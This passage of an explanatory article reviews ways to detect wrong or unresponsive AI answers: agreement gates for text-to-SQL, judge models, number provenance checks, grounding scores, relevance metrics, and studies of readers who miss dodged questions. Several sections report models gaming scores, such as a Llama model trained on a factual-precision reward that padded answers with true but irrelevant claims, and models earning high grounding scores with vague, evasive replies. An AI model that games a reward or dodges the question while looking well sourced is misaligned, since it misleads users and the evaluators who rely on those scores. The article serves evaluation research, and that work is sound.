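The three other kinds, including invented tables, were also withheld every time. The wrong calculations included swaps between COUNT and COUNT DISTINCT, which was the mistake in the March orders query.

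The last column matters because the gate already withheld more than a third of these answers when nothing was wrong with them. Of the 40 answers it did not withhold before the intent was reversed, it withheld 29 afterwards. For partial answers, it withheld 28 of 40.

Venkat and Anjali planted a figure that appeared in no returned row, which is the error the check looks for. The perfect result for wrong figures therefore shows that the program works as written, but not how often a model makes that mistake.

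GPT-5.1's own errors were much harder to catch. The gate withheld 43.7% of the answers the model got wrong, but also 35.7% of those it got right. In total, it withheld about 180 wrong answers and about 395 right ones.

A planted error is easier to spot because it contradicts the question in a way the check's designers expected. If the user asks for the highest value and the query sorts for the lowest, a judge model has a good chance of detecting the error. Real misreadings are usually plausible, so the judge may accept them just as the model that wrote the query did. When the judge reported that an answer had missed the intent of the question, the answer was right only 32.5% of the time, so the warning was useful, but the judge gave it on at most 5.5% of answers.

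Planted errors can still be useful for training a detector. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained one entirely on false statements that a model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then applied it to 1,161 genuine reviews in which people had found 20 real errors. The detector caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest, so most of its flags would have been false alarms.

### Where the useful signal came from

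Venkat and Anjali recalculated the score with one part changed at a time. Almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from agreement, which they define as:

A = (answers whose query result matches that of the answer shown) / 5

The answer shown counts as matching itself, so A runs from 0.2 to 1. Two results can match even if one has extra columns.

The original score included a measure of agreement, but that measure usually had little effect on the result. The safety grade was the lower of the agreement grade and the grade for unsupported claims, and the latter dropped to zero if the judge found even one unsupported claim in the answer. The company had instructed the model to add comparisons and interpretation to its answers, which produced many such claims. In one answer, the model wrote that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" based on a single count.

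Unsupported claims triggered the cap on 30.0% of the answers. Of those, 71.9% were right, compared with 72.9% of all answers, so finding an unsupported claim was almost no help in judging whether the model had answered the question correctly. Unsupported claims are still a fault, and they may mislead users.

Venkat and Anjali then wrote a new rule that uses agreement as the score and keeps the other checks only as reasons to lower it. At least four of the five answers must agree for the gate to show an answer without a warning. Three bring a warning, and with two or fewer the gate withholds the answer. They fixed this rule before generating any answers to the questions in Spider, where GPT-5.1 then gave 910 right answers and 73 wrong ones:

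| Rule | AUROC, BIRD | AUROC, Spider | Right answers withheld, Spider | Wrong answers withheld, Spider | Wrong answers shown without a warning, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.624 | 0.566 | 446 | 40 | 30 |
| Agreement alone | 0.721 | 0.749 | 34 | 26 | 40 |
| Agreement with the other checks | 0.730 | 0.725 | 80 | 26 | 31 |

The original score stopped the most wrong answers on Spider, but only by withholding nearly half of the right ones.

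The last two rows show the effect of adding the other checks to agreement. On Spider, these checks removed 157 right answers and 9 wrong ones from the group shown without a warning. All nine wrong answers now carried a warning, but the gate withheld no additional wrong answers. It withheld 46 more right answers and showed the rest of the 157 with an unnecessary warning.

The checks did better on a second run of BIRD, but they still removed almost five right answers from the unmarked group for every wrong one (218 right and 46 wrong). Venkat and Anjali point out that both benchmarks have clean databases, whereas they designed the checks for records with missing tables and placeholder codes. The checks may be more useful on such records, but nobody has measured this.

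A check can also work on one set of questions and fail on another. On BIRD, only 6.5% of answers based on an empty result were right in the first run. On Spider, 73.0% were right, perhaps because some of its small databases hold nothing that fits the question.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

Agreement shows whether a model reads a question the same way each time, but a model can repeat the same misreading. If all five of the shop's queries use COUNT(\*), all five return 5, and the wrong number of customers gets the highest possible agreement score. The system that was asked about water "used" also chose the same storage tables in repeated runs. On Spider, at least four of the five samples agreed on 40 of GPT-5.1's 73 wrong answers.

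In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 more answers for each wrong answer to a set of trivia and science questions. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. A common measure of how much answers vary separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

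That drop follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error already has full agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with it. More worryingly, across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were not. These models are now old, but if newer ones follow the same pattern, checks based on agreement will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

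*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar problem with hard multiple-choice science questions. Graduate students collected 50 answers to each question from several OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The problem was milder in a smaller test of newer models, where Claude Opus 4.7 was that consistent on 88% of the questions and wrong on 36% of those.

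These rates are too high to apply to database questions. The science questions were chosen to be difficult, a few of the answer keys may be wrong, and the models tended to avoid option D, which can make their answers match for reasons unrelated to the subject.

Easy database questions have the same problem, though. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, separated BIRD questions that needed ratios, grouping or nested queries from simpler ones. Agreement between a model's queries predicted correctness less well on the simpler questions, with an AUROC of 0.638 against 0.690 on the others. When a question needs complicated logic, a model that has trouble with it tends to write a different query each time, and the disagreement signals a likely error. On simple questions, the queries more often agree on a wrong answer.

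### Asking a judge, or a second model

A judge model can check whether the query fits the question, which a count of matching results cannot do. In Richardson's tests on BIRD, agreement alone reached an AUROC of 0.675, single judges reached between 0.72 and 0.78, and a combination of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.82. With the best combination of signals, a system could answer 27% of the questions with an error rate of 24% on those answers. This result is modest, but the model writing the queries was weak and got fewer than half of them right. No threshold on agreement alone could select a group of answers with an error rate of 40% or less.

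One of Richardson's smaller experiments suggests that a judge needs to know what terms mean in the database. With only the question and the query, the judge had an AUROC of 0.692. Adding the list of tables and columns made no real difference (0.688), but adding BIRD's hints, which often explain what a term means in that database, raised it to 0.724.

The judge already in Venkat and Anjali's system was designed to list faults, and it ranked answers much less well than agreement did. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also asked GPT-5.1 directly how likely each answer was to be right. This new judge did about as well as agreement on BIRD. On Spider, it scored 0.805 against 0.749 for agreement, and combining the two methods by simple average scored 0.837.

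Part of that gain may come from similarities between the models. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers, and the labels came from another OpenAI model. When Venkat and Anjali instead counted an answer as right only if its result exactly matched the reference, the judge did worse than agreement, and the average's gain on Spider shrank from 0.088 to 0.027.

A second model from a different company gave a more dependable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28.0% of them. GPT-5.1 was still right on 81.0% of the disputed questions, so a disagreement is a reason to check the answer again, but it usually doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Using disagreement between the two models to break ties between answers with equal agreement raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. Some of the gain remained when answers had to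 match the reference exactly.

Two different models can still make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

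Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share rises to 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share to 2.0%, so a more accurate checker can help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

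The correlations in this example come from their experiments, which used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

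Other studies disagree about how much models' errors overlap. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance.

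If an organisation has never written down what it means by a word such as "used", a second model won't have that definition either, so it may apply the same wrong meaning as the first.

### Who decides which answers were wrong?

All the detection rates for databases depend on the labels, and the labels in the first audit are uncertain. People checked only ten of the Spider answers and agreed with the model's label on all of them, but ten is too few to estimate an error rate. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the same BIRD answers with a rebuilt version of the grader, the share of right answers rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. Agreement did better than the original score under both sets of labels, so that comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

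Comparing a query's results with those of a reference query doesn't need a model's judgement, but it accepts queries that are right only by luck. *SynSQL* (2026) required queries to be correct on a second database as well, and measured accuracy on BIRD fell by 6–9%.

Wrong labels can undermine a formal guarantee too. The systems studied in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* write fifty queries per question and withhold the answer if too few agree. A statistical method uses labelled examples to set the threshold, so that on average no more than 10% of questions should receive a wrong answer. The labels came from comparing query results with a reference on one database. When two SQL experts judged the answers from two models, the wrong-answer rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The statistics were sound, but they only limited how often answers failed to match the reference.

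Venkat and Anjali founded the company whose score they tested, which is a reason for caution, though most of their results are unfavorable to the product and they have published the code and data. The version they tested was rebuilt from the design documents and differs in places from the one customers use.

The 43.7% describes the whole set of checks, and the audit doesn't show how many of those answers the number check stopped. The audit includes a test that removes the "numbers" part from the score, and this hardly changes the AUROC. But that part always equals 1 when the system can measure it, so the test removes a constant. The number check works by capping the score at 0.59, and the test left that cap in place.

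### A number check on its own

An audit by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), tests a number check on its own. It uses FinanceBench, a benchmark of questions about company filings. The benchmark's public release includes 150 questions, each with a reference answer and the page of the filing that holds the evidence. It also includes 2,400 answers that 16 AI set-ups gave in 2023. People had marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

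Tesseract Academy took the 1,617 answers that gave a figure and tested whether the figure appeared in the source. The check uses no AI model. It ran once against the evidence page and once against the whole filing:

| Where the check looked | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | Unflagged answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% | 78.0% |
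| The whole filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% | 68.6% |

Without any check, 68.8% of the answers were right. Of the answers that passed a check of the evidence page, 78.0% were right, which is a useful gain for a test that takes very little effort. But the other 22% were still not correct, and more than half of the answers the check flagged were right.

Searching the whole filing for an answer's figures did not help identify wrong answers, since the answers this check flagged were wrong slightly less often than the average answer. Tesseract Academy attributes this to coincidental matches. A typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so almost any plausible figure will turn up somewhere in the filing.

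Some of those matches are probably cases of "right number, wrong account", such as last year's revenue given as this year's. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this problem, because similar facts recur across the sections of a filing, across years and across comparable firms. Even a correct number can therefore rest on the wrong evidence. Searching the whole document cannot distinguish accidental matches or misplaced figures from right answers.

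The better result also depended on help that a working system would not have. The evidence page came from the benchmark, where it was chosen because it answers the question, so restricting the check to that page added some information about what the user wanted. Tesseract Academy recommends that companies check figures against the passage their system retrieved, which is a different test. If the system retrieves the wrong year's page and copies a number from it correctly, the number will pass. The 57.4% may therefore be too high for ordinary use.

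A check that looks for an answer's figure on the cited page can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging a correct answer that the model had to calculate. FinanceBench asks for quantities such as how many days a company takes to pay its suppliers, which may appear nowhere in the filing. Of 51 reference answers that were numbers, 32 did not appear in the cited evidence.

The natural remedy is to accept a figure if arithmetic on the page's numbers can produce it, but this lets through nearly every error that the first check caught. When Tesseract Academy applied this rule to the 638 flagged answers, it accepted 629 of them, and 45.8% of those were wrong. Almost any answer passes because the page has so many numbers. A page with 69 numbers has 2,346 pairs, and adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair gives thousands of possible figures.

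A narrower test, which checked the arithmetic in answers that showed their working, was much more precise. When a stated sum did not come out as claimed, the answer was wrong 91% of the time, which is a good reason to block it. But this happened in only 1.4% of the answers, so the test caught 4% of the errors.

The models from 2023 were wrong far more often than current ones, and flags are justified less often when fewer answers are wrong. In a set-up where 78% of the answers were wrong, 93% of the flags were justified, compared with only 21% of the flags in a set-up where 11% of the answers were wrong. A company that ran the same check on a good modern system should expect most of its flags to fall on right answers.

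### Grounding and correctness scored separately

Searching for a figure is a crude way to check sourcing, and a careful reading of the evidence might do better. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to estimate how much better. They study systems that answer questions about long earlier conversations, including their own, QEMem. For 240 questions, a judge model compared every factual claim in each answer with the original conversation. Each answer also had a separate label for whether it was correct.

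QEMem's answers were fully grounded 77.7% of the time. They were both correct and fully grounded 73.2% of the time, and another 17.9% were correct but contained at least one claim without full support. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Fully grounded | Not fully grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.2% | 17.9% |
| Not correct | 4.5% | 4.4% |

If a company withheld every answer that was not fully grounded, it would stop about half of the wrong answers and lose about a fifth of the right ones. The two audits found a similar share of wrong answers using quite different checks. In the wrong answers that remained, the conversation would support every claim. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that names only some of the things a question asks for.

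Ranking the systems by grounding was also misleading. SimpleMem, an older system, had a higher share of fully grounded answers (82.3%) than QEMem, though the difference was within the margin of error. But on the full set of 1,540 questions, QEMem answered 91.4% correctly and SimpleMem only 81.2%.

Longer answers were fully grounded less often because each extra claim could fail. Two other systems made about five or six claims per answer, compared with fewer than three for QEMem, and their answers were fully grounded only 62–66% of the time. When the judge scored only the claims that made up the answer itself, the gap between these two systems and QEMem almost disappeared.

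The 4.5% figure for answers that were grounded but wrong is based on only a few cases in a small sample, so the true share could easily be half or twice that. The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers examined 29 disputed judgements by hand, they found errors in nine.

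## What happens when benchmarks and readers rely on sourcing alone?

If a developer ranks or trains models by sourcing alone, the safest answer makes few claims and keeps them vague.

If each claim in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all *n* claims are supported is 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one claim, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. Real claims are not independent, but Li and colleagues' tests on long conversations showed the same pattern.

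Vagueness helps an answer pass a citation check because a source that supports a statement also supports everything that follows from it. A report that establishes "revenue fell because two large customers left" also establishes "revenue fell because the company lost business" and "the company had some difficulties". Each version tells the reader less than the one before, but a model can keep weakening a supported statement this way and it will still pass.

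If a scoring scheme fails an answer only for unsupported claims, a refusal that makes no claims can't fail.

### Two early warnings

Developers have known for years that they need a second score in addition to one for sourcing. In 2022, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind described GopherCite, a model that answers a question and backs the answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Human raters judged separately whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to establish it. An answer counted as good only if it was both.

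A year later, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate the answers of four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. The engines with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness. Liu and colleagues attributed this to copying, because text copied from a web page matches its citation almost perfectly but may have little to do with what the user asked.

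Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off. The usefulness ratings were also only impressions, and people may have found some answers useful because of confident but unsupported claims. Still, a company choosing among these engines by citation accuracy would probably have picked one its users liked less.

### Disqualifying answers that avoid the question

Google researchers later built the second score into a public benchmark. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe 1,719 tasks, each with a document, a request about it and an instruction to use nothing else. Judge models ask two things about each response:

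1. Does it address the user's request well enough to be eligible?
2. Does the document support every claim that needs support?

A response counts as accurate only if it answers the user's question and the source document supports it. In one example, the document is a company's annual financial report, and the user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this, but the judges should disqualify it because it gives no reasons. In another example, the user asks what caused the Great Depression, and the response describes it as a difficult time "with many causes and effects."

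Jacovi and colleagues published the scores of nine models before and after disqualifying ineligible responses. The difference is the share of responses that were grounded but ineligible. It was small, between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points when averaged over the judges and both halves of the benchmark, though the text of the paper gives a range of 1% to 5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8% to 82.9% and from first place to second. All nine models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

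These figures are probably too low, because the benchmark disqualified a response only if all three judges rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule so that the benchmark would focus on grounding and remove only the worst responses.

The three judges were also poor at deciding whether a response was eligible. On a test set of 450 labelled responses, each was correct only 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that 300 of the 450 responses had the same label, so the judges did little better than always giving that label, which would have been correct 66.7% of the time.

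The benchmark was also new, so developers had not had time to train models to exploit it. The small drop shows how often models gave evasive answers when they had little to gain by it.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues released version 2 in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, keeping the same tasks and the disqualification step but replacing the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They warn that models can "hack" a grounding score by ignoring what the user wanted, and repeat the example about revenue. They do not publish the scores from before disqualification, so readers cannot tell how much disqualification lowered them.

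A companion test in the same paper better shows how much a stricter check can catch. It asks questions about images, and people listed the essential facts for each question in advance. A judge model marks whether an answer covers those facts and, separately, whether it contradicts anything known. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers, but only 44.1% also covered the essential facts. About a fifth of its answers therefore contained no detected error but left out too much. Across the 15 models, this share ranged from 4% to 24%.

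Those answers were not all evasive. A model may leave out the year a locomotive entered service because it lacks that information. The gap also comes from a different task, so it can't be used to estimate the drop in version 2. But a judge needs much less discretion to check a list of required facts than to decide whether a response is good enough. Someone has to write the list, though, which is impossible for questions that users have not asked yet.

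### Training a model to be factual

A score from a weak benchmark can mislead people who choose between models. If developers use the same score as a training reward, it can also make the model worse.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this way. Their scoring software splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. Factual precision is the share of claims the results support.

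One of their early models showed how such a score can go wrong. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reply was detailed and had high factual precision, but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Their remedy was a reward with three parts. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is:

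reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and the judge's preference count. Chen and colleagues trained the model with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| What the reward included | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
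|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The last column comes from GPT-4o, which compared each model's answers with the original model's. A figure below 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the original.

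The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision and far more supported claims than the original model. Someone who looked only at those two measures would have thought it an improvement, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least often. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had raised both figures by adding true but general statements that were less relevant to the question.

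Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here, although Chen and colleagues warn that it can and report that it did in earlier projects. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped, since an answer whose only claim is supported scores 1/2, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 30 scores 30/31. The answers did become less detailed in a preparatory stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate whichever of its own answers had the highest precision. The average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5 during that stage.

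Adding the judge's preference to precision raised the last column from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. But with a high weight on detail, the figure fell below 50% again. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another method for training models to be factual, also rewards general answer quality and penalizes excessive length.

GPT-4o compared the answers as a whole, so the last column may reflect their style or organisation as well as their relevance. No people checked the results, because human fact-checking would have cost about $4 per long answer. But the failure in the Wildes answer is clear without a judge.

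### Listeners who miss a dodged question

A benchmark can add a score for relevance, but readers have to notice on their own when an answer doesn't address the question. The best experimental evidence on whether people notice comes from politics and predates LLMs by a decade.

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed people a four-minute clip of a staged political debate. The moderator asked the second speaker about either health care or illegal drugs, and the speaker gave the same answer in both versions, about the need for universal health care. Viewers then chose the question he had been asked from four options: education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror.

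When the question was about health care, 88% of viewers with no special instructions chose correctly, compared with 39% when it was about drugs. Many of the others believed that the moderator had asked about health care, so the answer had changed their memory of the question.

Rogers and Norton also varied what viewers paid attention to and, in a later experiment, whether the text of the question stayed on the screen during the answer. These are the results when the speaker had dodged the question about drugs:

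| Experiment | Condition | Chose the question that was asked |
|---|---|---|
| First | No special instructions | 39% |
| First | Told to attend to whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| First | Told to attend to whether the speakers answered the questions | 69% |
| Fourth | Question not displayed during the answer | 39% |
| Fourth | Question displayed during the answer | 88% |

Viewers who were thinking about whether they liked the speaker did no better than blind guessing, which would have produced 25%. Yet the mismatch was easy to see. When 48 other people simply read the answer, 94% matched it to health care.

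The dodge worked because the two topics were similar. In the second experiment, which used audio, 54% of listeners identified the question when it was about drugs, compared with 70% when it was about the War on Terror. Listeners also rated the speaker lower on trust, honesty and related qualities when the question was about the War on Terror (2.75 out of 6) than when it was about drugs (3.28). The 3.28 rating was not significantly different from the 3.46 he received for answering the question properly.

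This is a problem for data questions, where the wrong quantity is usually very similar to the right one. For example, the numbers of purchases and customers in one shop in the same month are much more alike than drug policy and health care.

In the third experiment, the speaker either dodged the question smoothly or answered it with pauses and "um"s. Listeners preferred the dodger, by 3.24 to 2.78. If people judge AI answers the same way, they may prefer a fluent answer to a similar question over a hesitant answer to the one they asked. Training a model on user ratings could then encourage it to dodge questions.

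The experiments measured whether people remembered the question, which is not quite the same as noticing that the speaker had avoided it. Keeping the question on the screen would help people remember it even if they never compared it with the answer. The difference matters because of a result in the second experiment. Among listeners who heard the dodge about drugs, those who remembered the real question rated the speaker about as highly as those who did not. The listeners who remembered it either had not noticed the dodge or did not mind it.

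A chat window usually shows the user's question just above the answer, which is close to the most helpful condition in the table. Readers lose that help when someone copies the number into a slide or an email. A short label may not make up for the missing question. Rogers and Norton suspect that vague captions in televised debates, such as "the economy", could make dodging easier because they fit the dodge as well as the question. Labeling the shop's 5 "March sales" would create the same problem.

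### Answers that repeat the question's words

LLMs often begin by paraphrasing the user's request, which can make an answer seem to address the request when it doesn't. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) call this effect an "illusion of relevance" in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, for which they watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using LLMs for half an hour on tasks from their own work.

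One participant asked about a particular impairment. The answer named that impairment at the top, but the result it gave was about blind people. Another participant wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The first answer opened by mentioning storytelling, and the participant only later realised that the papers listed were not about it. A paper's title could also seem to fit the question when its contents did not.

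The participants often blamed themselves first, rereading their prompts for something they had left out before comparing the answer with the prompt part by part. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe this as laborious, because the answer's opening lines had already suggested that everything matched. One participant had learned to skip the answer's first paragraph.

Some of these trained researchers needed several steps to find the mismatch, even though they knew what they had asked. The study is too small to show how often people miss a mismatch altogether. It also did not capture most quick decisions to accept an answer, because people rarely say them aloud.

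### Do irrelevant citations raise trust?

A citation could make readers more careful by giving them something to check. It could also reassure them enough that they don't check anything.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

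The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so a single citation gave nearly all the increase. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised the rating by 0.39 points compared with no citations. The rating was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, but still 0.13 points higher than with none.

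According to the paper's summary, trust rose significantly even with random citations. That seems too strong, because the published tables include no test of whether the remaining 0.13 points could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

The gap between valid and random citations is puzzling because, for about 90% of the answers with citations, participants had no way of telling the two apart. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%.

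The 9.8% figure is more useful than the trust scores. People have to move the mouse to a link before they can click on it, so they opened the cited pages for at most about one answer in ten. The true share may be much lower, since some will have read the address and stopped there. More than half of the participants who saw citations (114 of 197) never checked one. They were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, though, and someone preparing a budget might check more often.

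People who checked a citation in an answer tended to trust that answer less. The study cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts.

A much larger study found a similar result for irrelevant citations, though it shows only a correlation. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer, collecting about 12,000 votes. A model also classified each cited page in roughly 800 of the conversations as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim attached to it.

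Answers with more supporting citations won more votes, but so did answers with more irrelevant citations. The associations were almost equally strong, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in a statistical model of the votes. The number of contradicting citations had no significant association with the votes.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation. A system that searches more widely may write a better answer and also attach more citations of every kind, so people may have voted for the answer and paid little attention to the links. Even so, answers did not lose votes for irrelevant citations, so a company that used such votes to improve its product would have little reason to remove those citations.

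### What nobody has tested on cited data answers

In both studies of citations, "irrelevant" means that a cited page does not bear on the claim, a sourcing fault that a good citation check should catch. Neither study tested what happens when the citation is perfect but the answer responds to a different question. Ding and colleagues did not alter any answers to make them miss the question, and Miroyan and colleagues did not record whether answers addressed the question.

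The debate experiments tested unresponsive answers, but the listeners had not asked the questions themselves and the speaker cited nothing. It is hard to guess whether asking the question and seeing citations would make an unresponsive answer easier or harder to notice. People who type a question know what they want to find out, which should help them notice a mismatch. But they may also assume that the system has understood them, and a number with a link beside it gives them little reason to doubt that assumption.

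The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give people the shop owner's question and one of two replies, "There were 5 purchases in March" or "5 customers bought in March". Some would see the reply alone, and others would see it with a link to the table of orders or a check mark beside the 5. They would then ask everyone how many customers the shop had in March, and record who answered 5 and who opened the table. If more people wrongly answered 5 when they saw the link or the check mark, then a truthful sign of good sourcing would be making this mistake more likely.

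## Can software check whether an answer is relevant?

Readers often fail to notice that an answer addresses a slightly different question, so developers have tried to detect this with software. The methods below all take the user's question as an input, so the argument that rules out pure sourcing checks does not apply to them. How well they work depends on their other inputs, such as the query or the source.

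### Rebuilding the question from the answer

If a reply answers a question, someone who sees only the reply should be able to guess the question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *RAGAS*, a set of automatic tests for systems that answer from documents, turned this idea into a relevance score:

1. A language model receives the answer, but not the original question, and writes a question that the answer would fit.
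2. It repeats this to produce *n* questions. Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the documentation for the current software, gives three as the default.
3. Another model turns the original question *q* and each new question qᵢ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
4. The software measures how similar each new embedding is to the original and averages the results.

relevance = (1/n) × Σ cos(E(q), E(qᵢ))

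Here E(q) is the embedding of *q*. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the documentation's example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. The model can rebuild only questions about location from the reply "France is in western Europe", so the score should fall.

Word counts can stand in for embeddings to make the calculation short enough to do by hand. If no question repeats a word, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by √(words in one question × words in the other). The shop owner's question, "How many customers bought from us in March?", has eight words. With one rebuilt question per reply, the scores are:

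| Reply | Rebuilt question | Score | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 customers bought in March" | How many customers bought in March? | 6/√48 = 0.87 | yes |
| "5 customers bought in March" | How many customers bought in March? | 6/√48 = 0.87 | no, false label |
| "2 new customers bought in March" | How many new customers bought in March? | 6/√56 = 0.80 | no, wrong quantity |
| "There were 5 purchases in March" | How many purchases were there in March? | 4/√56 = 0.53 | no, wrong quantity |
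| "3 people shopped with you in March" | How many people shopped with you in March? | 4/√64 = 0.50 | yes |

The false reply scores the same as the true one because the rebuilt question no longer contains the number. Es and colleagues intended the score to ignore factual accuracy. The bigger problem is that both replies about the wrong quantity score higher than a correct reply in different words.

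A real embedding model would treat people who shopped as much the same as customers who bought, which would raise the last score. But it would also link a purchase to buying, which would raise the score above it. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and adding the word "new" changes the target quantity while the question is still about customers in March.

The score also has no natural pass mark. In the documentation, a direct and complete answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) tested a system at Ericsson. When the system had found the right passage, its average relevance score ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, depending on the embedding model and language model. A company that copied another company's threshold could therefore reject nearly every answer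 or almost none.

### How accurate is the rebuilt question?

To test the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write two answers to each of 50 questions about recent Wikipedia topics, one normal and one deliberately incomplete. Human judges then chose the more relevant answer in each pair. The relevance score matched their choices 78% of the time, compared with 95% for the same toolkit's test of sourcing. When ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the judges' choices 52% of the time. When it was asked to pick the better answer, it matched them 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

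Es and colleagues say that the differences between the answers were often subtle. But leaving out part of an answer is also a different failure from fully answering the wrong question, so we can learn little from the 78% about cases like the March reply.

A more recent test has a similar limitation. *ragR* (2026), which brings these scores to the programming language R, compared them with human ratings in three experiments of 30 questions each. In two of the experiments, people rated every answer fully relevant, while the software gave averages of 0.95 and 0.88. These averages are close to the human ratings, but with no irrelevant answers in either experiment, they don't show whether the software can detect one.

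In one of the Ericsson tests, relevance averaged 0.78 when the system had found the right passage and 0.74 when it had found the wrong one. A separate score for factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.24. A relevance score can reasonably stay high for a false answer on the right topic, because it isn't meant to measure truth. Still, a user who saw only the relevance score would have had almost no warning of that drop. Roychowdhury and colleagues also found that some of the rebuilt questions were trivial paraphrases and others were wrong.

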